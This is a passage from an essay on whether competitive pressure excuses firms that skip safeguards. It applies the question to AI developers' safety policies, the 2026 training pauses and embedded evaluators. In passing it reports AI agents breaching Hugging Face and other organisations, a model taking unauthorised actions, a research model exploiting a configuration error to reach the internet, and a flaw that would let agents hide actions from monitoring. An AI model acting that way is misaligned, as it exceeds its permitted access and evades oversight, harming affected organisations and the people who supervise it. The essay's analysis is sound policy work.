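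Profits are a crude measure of a firm's competitive position, but they show where this limit is unclear. In the first two rows of the table, no users leave. In the third, the firm has $150m in profit before it pays, and 6 million of its users then move to rivals, as in the earlier example.

| Firm's yearly profit without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Each rival's profit | Behind its rivals after paying? | Survival at risk? |
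|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $900m | $500m | No | No |
| $1bn | $900m | $950m | Yes | No |
| $150m | −$70m | $180m | Yes | Yes |

The firm in the first row has no excuse, because it stays ahead even after losing $100m. Silver and Garofalo say that a firm may have to absorb a disadvantage if it keeps a net advantage.

The second firm loses its lead but still makes $900m a year, so it's hard to see how its vital interests are under threat, and the argument for an excuse depends on such a threat. The firm would still have an excuse if falling behind were enough. Silver and Garofalo hold that a competitive disadvantage threatens a firm's vital interests, but also that an insubstantial disadvantage doesn't excuse the firm. It would be better to treat a disadvantage as evidence of danger, and then check the firm's accounts to confirm or refute it. Losing the lead might be enough in an industry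 where firms that fall behind soon fail, but the firm would have to show that its industry is like that.

The third firm has the strongest claim to be excused, but it must have tried the alternatives. It could raise its price, or buy only the part of the safeguard that protects its users if the supplier will sell it separately. It could also ask its rivals to adopt the safeguard together, though competition law may get in the way. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018), in *Doing Good Together*, note that such agreements look suspect on a purely economic reading of that law, because they may raise prices for consumers. A firm that asked the competition authority for permission and was refused would have better evidence that it had no alternative than one that never asked.

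Whether the cost recurs also matters. Silver and Garofalo think one-off help, such as making protective equipment during the Covid pandemic, will rarely put a firm at a disadvantage. A safeguard that costs $100m every year is more likely to.

They also accept that a firm may have an excuse for doing wrong first if moving first has a demonstrated advantage. This is harder to accept, because in a close race each of the five developers could correctly predict that it would suffer if another cut safety first. All five would then have an excuse for starting a decline that none of them wanted.

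### Whether the firm could leave the market

Unlike the people in Silver and Garofalo's imagined contest, who have to fight, a firm chose its market and can usually leave it by selling off the product, moving into another business or closing down.

Leaving the market may put a company with only one product out of business, which is what it's trying to avoid. It may also not help users if they all move to equally dangerous rivals. But being able to leave weakens the comparison with Hobbes, whose frightened people have nowhere else to go. It also matters what the firm knew when it entered. If its founders could see that no company survived in the market without endangering its users, they exposed themselves to the pressure they now complain about. A firm whose rivals became careless after it had built its business deserves more sympathy.

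Silver and Garofalo allow that a firm's vital interests may depend on its purpose. If so, a company founded to make a dangerous technology safer can't easily justify leaving out a safeguard by saying that it was protecting its vital interests.

### Heath on market failures

Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), defends competition but limits what firms may do to win. He compares markets with sport. Runners would save themselves a lot of trouble if none of them trained, but spectators enjoy the results of their rivalry. Buyers benefit from a price war in the same way, so a petrol station owner needn't ask, before cutting his prices, how he would feel if the station across the road did the same.

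Competition of this kind is supposed to make the economy efficient, meaning that no change could benefit one person without harming another. It can't do so where there are market failures, such as pollution that a factory doesn't pay for or defects that only the seller knows about. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022) sums up Heath's rule for managers as "Do not exploit market failures." In his 2007 paper he describes Hungarian paprika makers who, after privatisation, added ground-up old paint to their spice to improve its colour. Much of the paint contained lead, and in 1994 it poisoned people across the country. Buyers couldn't tell which paprika contained paint, so honest producers lost out to cheats and came under pressure to copy them.

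A developer that conceals its product's death rate in the mixed case does much the same as the paprika makers. In the shared-risk case, the market failure is that 90% of the loss from a disaster falls on outsiders, and here Heath's approach may be stricter than the argument against lone payments. Brennan explains in *Joseph Heath, Morality, Competition, and the Firm* that managers aren't supposed to aim at efficiency themselves. They should follow rules that make the market efficient when people generally keep to them, just as baseball players follow the rules without trying to maximise the spectators' fun. If one such rule is that every developer must pay for its share of the protection, a lone firm that doesn't pay breaks the rule, even though its payment would achieve nothing. An excuse could then make the firm less blameworthy.

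Silver and Garofalo report an example from Heath's "But Everyone Else Is Doing It" (2018), in which American pulp and paper companies around 2009 burned more fossil fuel to profit from a regulatory loophole. They did so to avoid bankruptcy, although the harm to the environment was clear. The details match a scheme that The Nation's *Pulp Nonfiction* describes. Paper mills already ran on "black liquor", a carbon-rich by-product of pulping, and by adding diesel to it they could claim a tax credit for mixed fuels. A witness in Canadian parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca said the credit had existed for five years before the industry worked this out.

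Whether a mill has an excuse depends partly on when it acted. The first mill to add diesel wasn't copying anyone, so it needs to show that it was in trouble for some other reason. Once competitors were receiving the money, a mill that refused it might have been unable to match their prices. Heath calls such firms excused rather than justified, so on his view the extra pollution was still wrong.

He distrusts Kavka's distinction between offensive and defensive violations, because in a collective action problem "everyone regards the actions of everyone else as 'offensive' and their own as 'defensive.'" He instead excuses a firm only if it has lobbied for rules that would have stopped it from acting wrongly, a condition that outsiders can check. To be excused, a mill would have had to ask Congress to close the loophole. The industry seems to have done little to earn the excuse. According to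 the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *Paper Industry Profits from 'Black Liquor' Tax Credits*, the industry took billions of dollars in 2009 and then used a different biofuel credit to save hundreds of millions more.

The 2018 excuse is hard to reconcile with Heath's earlier work. In 2007 he wrote that a good sport faced with a dirty opponent takes the high road, even if she often loses as a result. A review of his 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, lists this among his rules for business. The two positions are consistent if morality requires the high road and the excuse covers people who fail to take it. But then the excuse should be hard to qualify for, or the rule will have little force when competitors play dirty.

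Brennan challenges Heath from the other side. Brennan thinks a firm might be justified in persuading regulators to rig the market if most of its competitors have already done so and it will go under otherwise. The firm would be like a student who cheats in a class graded on a curve after everyone else has cheated with the professor's help. This is plausible when the firm only recovers what its rivals took from it, but much less so in the mixed case, where it would recover its losses at the expense of its users.

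### Whether competition has its own morality

Heath thinks that people in a market are temporarily and partly exempt from everyday morality. In *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, Baily (2014) argues that everyday morality can accommodate competitive acts, and that Heath fails to show that competition has a separate, adversarial morality.

A simple example supports Baily. A baker who sells better bread than the baker next door may ruin him, but she does nothing wrong, because he had no right to his customers. We don't need a special morality for business to see this. Leaving out the safeguard is different because users have a claim to reasonable protection.

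If Baily is right, a developer can't defend itself by saying that business has its own rules. It can still appeal to competitive pressure, since under ordinary morality, too, people under pressure deserve less blame. But it must then meet the ordinary standard, and most of us would expect someone to give up a lot of money rather than let 20 people die. Heath might well agree about this case, since his exemptions don't cover exploiting market failures.

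### What managers owe to shareholders

A manager might say that she had no right to spend $100m of the shareholders' money. Shareholders receive what is left after the firm has paid everyone else, so they depend heavily on managers' good faith.

But a duty to shareholders doesn't cancel duties to other people, and neither Brennan's view nor Heath's allows a manager to harm users to protect a dividend. Brennan points out that a lawyer may not dump toxins in the ocean to keep her client out of jail, and that shareholder theory, properly understood, limits managers in the same way. According to Rauterberg (2016), Heath thinks managers should maximise shareholders' wealth if, and only if, doing so makes society as a whole more efficient.

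If a firm would have an excuse for doing wrong, its managers may feel bound to do wrong on its behalf. Silver and Garofalo don't settle whether that duty could justify them. Still, a manager who expects this conflict can tell shareholders in advance that she won't sell a product below a certain standard of safety. Investors who object can put their money elsewhere, while pedestrians endangered by an unsafe product can't opt out of the risk.

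Most shareholders took no part in the decision, so they have nothing to excuse. A shareholder who threatened to remove the board unless it dropped the safeguard shares the blame, and the prospect of a smaller return is a poor excuse.

### What an excused firm still owes

An excuse removes blame for an act, but the act is still wrong, so the people harmed can still demand repair. Silver and Garofalo doubt that competition should excuse firms from criminal punishment, and say that even if it could, firms would remain liable to compensate their victims.

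Repair would be expensive. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2m per life, the 20 avoidable deaths come to $284m a year. This gives an idea of the scale, though the department's figure isn't meant for setting compensation. Nobody could tell which 20 of the 30 dead users the safeguard would have saved, so the firm might pay every family two-thirds of $14.2m, or about $9.5m.

The safeguard costs only $100m, or $220m including the revenue lost if 6 million users leave. A firm that meant to compensate people on this scale would save money by protecting them instead. It can therefore plead necessity only if it expects to pay much less, or much later. A firm that can't pay now should at least accept the debt and give the families a claim on its future profits.

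Silver and Garofalo argue that society may also have a duty to limit the damage if it keeps a competitive market that leads to excusable harms. If the market's benefits don't justify those harms, they see a case for public ownership or a controlled monopoly, which could be held to account without the excuse of competitive pressure.

The firm also has to be candid. Silver and Garofalo say that having an excuse involves being able to communicate it, and the burden of proof is on the firm. It should publish its death rate, say which protection it has left out and let an outside auditor check whether the firm could have afforded that protection. If the firm objects that disclosure would drive its users away, then it has been keeping them by hiding a danger they wouldn't accept, a further wrong that competition does even less to excuse.

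Finally, the excuse lasts only as long as the pressure does. If a rival installs the safeguard, or a new investor provides enough money to pay for it, the firm has to check again whether it can afford the safeguard. If it pays out $100m in dividends that year, it can't claim that the safeguard would have ruined it.

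## How AI developers have argued and acted

A developer that won't bear a safety cost alone may claim that its restraint would change nothing, that it would make matters worse by handing the lead to less careful rivals, or that it would cost too much. The developer can support the third claim with its own accounts, but the first two depend on what its rivals would do and where the danger comes from. AI developers have made all three claims, often together. In 2026 two of them also took expensive safety steps on their own, which gives some evidence of how much restraint a competing firm can sustain.

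### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the protections needed at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026.

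Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on several developers, so what matters to society is their combined risk. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

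This claim is mainly about displacement. It goes further than premise 2 because it implies that a lone pause could do harm. It also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the firms that would overtake it. Lawfare points out that each lab may believe it is the more careful one and conclude that it should keep going.

Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It gave up its pledge because of this forecast, though it could have kept the pledge and added an exception for when rivals were racing ahead without safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to pause unless it could show that the exception applied. Under the new policy, it commits to delay only if certain conditions hold.

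Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME a blunter explanation, which PC Gamer quotes. He said Anthropic didn't feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". His remark could express any of the three arguments. PC Gamer took Anthropic to mean that being the only careful developer is futile, but that claim is hard to defend if each developer's systems add a separate risk.

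Anthropic may also have broken a promise by making the change. It says it always intended the policy to be a living document, so outsiders had some warning. It announced the change, gave its reasons and offered regular public reports on risk, which is roughly what a firm should do when it alters a promise. But some people may have relied on the old pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who turned down another job because of the pause pledge has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is better.

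### What Anthropic says it will do alone

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The table simplifies both.

| What AI systems become able to do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present filters, access controls and security | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
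| Stand in for the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Show the same for well-funded groups, which probably needs much stronger security |
| Sabotage important work without anyone noticing | Report on its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk | Argue convincingly that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
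| Automate the work of large research teams | Try ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Show that even leading states and the developer's own staff couldn't misuse the systems, and that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research. The gap between the standard and what Anthropic expects to do on its own is therefore widest where the protections would have to stop the strongest attackers and would probably cost the most.

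These dangers differ in how much one firm can reduce them alone. Theft is the closest to the shared-risk case. If five developers have equally capable models and a thief needs only one, securing four of them still leaves the thief a target, so the threshold is five. Misuse is partly similar, because a criminal whom one model refuses can try another. But a developer can reduce the danger that its own model will sabotage the developer's work or break into another company's computers, even if rivals are careless.

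### Anthropic's commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on other developers. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead. For example, if Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to make a model safe, it has to wait. If it needs nine months, it can stop waiting once its lead is no longer significant. This fits the argument from displacement well, since a firm with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken, but it offers little protection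 in a close race.

Anthropic has also committed to match or exceed its competitors' protections, and to delay its own work if necessary. This commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Because the condition depends on what rivals have achieved rather than what they have promised, five developers that adopted the same wording could wait for one another indefinitely. One careless rival would also release all the others from the commitment. Anthropic partly addresses the waiting problem by saying that it intends to invest in demonstrations of safety that others can understand, which would give its rivals some of the evidence they need.

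Anthropic's remaining commitment applies when a competitor adopts a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to adopt it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. A rival deciding whether to pay for a safeguard therefore has more reason to expect Anthropic to follow, which makes premise 2 harder for that rival to defend.

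The policy also restricts Anthropic's use of competition as a justification. If Anthropic decides that the industry is creating high risk, and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must report how its protections compare with theirs, what good its continued work would do and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The rule about regulation resembles Heath's lobbying condition for an excuse.

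However, Anthropic makes the comparison itself. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information, or if the trust asks for a review. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has its own clause about competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

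OpenAI's argument is closer to premise 2 than Anthropic's is. OpenAI seems to think that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, restricting a similar one may protect very few people, though it doesn't say that strict safeguards would make the world less safe. This reasoning can be true for misuse, but it is much less plausible for the harm that OpenAI's own models might do by acting without permission.

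Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One weakness is the word "meaningfully", because several developers could each loosen their safeguards slightly and call the change too small to matter. The clause could also start a downward spiral if every developer used it. If each keeps its safeguards only slightly better than those of the laxest firm, then when that firm cuts its safeguards, all the others may cut theirs too, and the laxest firm would set the standard for the rest.

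The best part of the clause is the promise to announce any adjustment, because outsiders can then dispute OpenAI's reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August.

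In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with an OpenAI report saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. OpenAI's position is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't show that a company may leave out a safeguard while it waits for one, because releasing a risky system is also a decision that a private company makes alone.

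### Whether a firm can lead by example and still plead futility

Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses "market-like forces" to spread them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks such effects are very strong and underestimated.

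If he is right, Anthropic can't also say that its own restraint would leave its rivals' conduct unchanged, unless rivals copy some kinds of restraint and not others. A competitor that is losing engineers over a publication policy can easily change the policy, but matching a year-long pause might cost it far more than losing the engineers would. The futility argument then covers only the expensive measures, and Anthropic needs separate evidence for each one that rivals wouldn't follow its example.

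The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the evidence from recruitment because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may tell the company what it hopes to hear, and its competitors may then overestimate how much the practice matters. He accepts that the effects are usually good. His more basic objection to the strategy is that Anthropic's place near the front encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safeguards, and he thinks the safeguards are still woefully inadequate.

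Amodei partly concedes this, saying that a leading company has more influence on safety but also speeds up the field. He replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that the strategy has worked, because they would have to estimate how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. The displacement argument depends on the same kind of estimate. If Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, its absence might slow them down, and the policy's warning about less careful developers taking over omits this possibility.

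Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Taken at face value, this promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, which makes it stricter than anything in the appendix. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.

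### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. When it announced this in August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI said that tighter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its new monitoring system added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

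Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that Anthropic had also paused training on some unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

OpenAI stopped again in September, this time suspending training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports an 11-day pause, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it ended on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. It also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI explains that it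 holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". He said no incident had caused the six-week postponement. His main reasons, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values.

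UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects have continued during Anthropic's postponement, which will make up for some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

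### Whether these were lone sacrifices

Most of these steps resemble the mixed case more than the shared-risk case. When a developer's agents break into other companies' systems, the developer owes those companies better containment whatever its rivals do. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. Those organisations would have had little reason to accept that containment was pointless until OpenAI's competitors improved theirs.

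The September pause also produced benefits that didn't depend on what rivals did. OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. An attacker could have exploited the flaw to run code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

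Anthropic's postponement in November is harder to classify. Better alignment protects people from Anthropic's own models, so the company has a reason to work on it even if no other developer does. Protecting the weights from theft achieves less if thieves can take an equally capable model from another developer. To that extent, Anthropic is bearing a cost for a collective goal without knowing whether its rivals will do the same.

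In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acted without that confidence, probably because the incidents hurt them directly, through embarrassment, security work and the prospect of regulation. Responsible Care's members likewise did better on accidents at their own plants than on pollution.

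### What the pauses cost

The 11-day pause was about 3% of a year, and a six-week delay is about 12%. Neither is nearly burdensome enough to ruin a firm. Anthropic went public on 19 November, less than three months after news of its summer pause, and was valued at $2 trillion on the first day, though this later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Evidently, it didn't lose its place in the industry by pausing for a few weeks. The warning in its policy that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research may still be right about a pause of a year or more, which nobody has tried.

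Competition puts pressure on these companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let China take the lead. Anthropic now also has public shareholders to satisfy. But these figures describe the whole industry and don't measure what a particular safeguard would cost one company.

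*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. This complicates the claim that careful firms lose their customers, since a company already turning customers away has less to lose, at least for a while, from releasing its next model late. It has more to lose if customers leave for good or if the delay lets a rival build a better model.

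Other developers didn't simply follow OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. Its view is evidence for premise 2 if a slowdown would work only with Meta's participation. If the others could reach the goal without Meta, they are in something like a stag hunt.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI promised something similar. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also can't show whether a company monitors its own use of the model properly.

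Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun to receive this access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools. They can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of how the models work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

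Anthropic compares the scheme to the inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," whereas banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. thezvi adds that the labs haven't provided the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and openness is expensive and annoying. He still thinks letting the evaluators in does good.

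METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October. The review shows what outsiders can contribute, but it was a limited pilot, much less than the permanent access Anthropic has given METR.

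### What a matched pledge shows

OpenAI's pledge looks like a response to another firm's example, because it came afterwards and the two schemes are similar, but OpenAI may have reached its decision independently. Both companies had recently had agents break into other organisations, and both faced worried employees and politicians. Apollo Research wrote on 29 September that it had spent the last couple of months moving towards embedded evaluation, so the idea was probably already spreading before Amodei's September essay.

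To measure Anthropic's influence, we would have to know how likely OpenAI was to make the pledge anyway, which we can't tell from the matched pledge itself. Suppose Anthropic's announcement raised that chance to 90% and never discouraged OpenAI from pledging. If the chance would otherwise have been 10%, there is an 89% probability that Anthropic's example was decisive, since 80 of the 90 percentage points are due to it. That probability falls to 44% if OpenAI was already 50% likely to pledge, and to 11% if it was already 80% likely.

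OpenAI could promise to let evaluators in while giving up almost nothing, and the promise stopped Anthropic from being the only company that could advertise such a scheme to recruits. That would still count as influence of the kind Amodei describes, but the pledge would lower the risk only once evaluators had real access and their findings changed what the company did. A rival's willingness to copy a measure that requires little sacrifice also doesn't show that it would copy a delay of several months.

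Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is further evidence that this practice is spreading, but it makes the cause harder to identify. Meta could therefore accept a common rule on evaluation while rejecting a common slowdown. This suggests that a developer hoping others will follow should consider their costs when choosing its first step.

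### Calls for common rules

Developers have called for common rules with increasing urgency. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter about controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories asked the American government to help develop tools for future coordination, not to slow anything down yet. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. Signing it commits no company to anything, but having the tools ready would help if developers later agreed to slow down.

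Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that in September OpenAI called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman also discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival labs. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* later reported that he had described to employees three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that getting all the leading developers to agree would be difficult.

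The two companies published more detailed proposals on 30 November. Amodei wants a federal law with risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. The law would let regulators block a model that was too dangerous. OpenAI proposes that labs agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. This proposal has a weakness that Responsible Care also had. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would check whether labs respect the limits or what would happen if one didn't.

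Capability is also hard to measure. OpenAI suggests tracking it partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between labs. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, but the company has promised to publish them even though they are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would give its rivals some of the assurance that conditional commitments require.

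A large developer may also want regulation because it hinders new competitors. Anthropic's policy says authorities should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and Amodei says complying with a new law shouldn't protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. These are signs of good faith, since a company interested only in protection from competitors and lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's lobbyists take the same positions when legislators draft a bill.

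Anthropic has introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones, although its rivals are not bound to do the same. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor. The two rules may not cover the same models, but the gap suggests that Anthropic accepts a short delay alone and would accept one four to six times as long if its rivals had to as well. That position is reasonable if the longer wait would help only when every company observed it. But if the longer wait is needed to find out whether Anthropic's own model is dangerous, the company has a reason to wait the full 60 days now.

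OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It argues that without shared standards, a lab that slows down can't tell whether others are slowing down too. Embedded evaluators could help with this if companies let them report on the pace of training as well as on safety.
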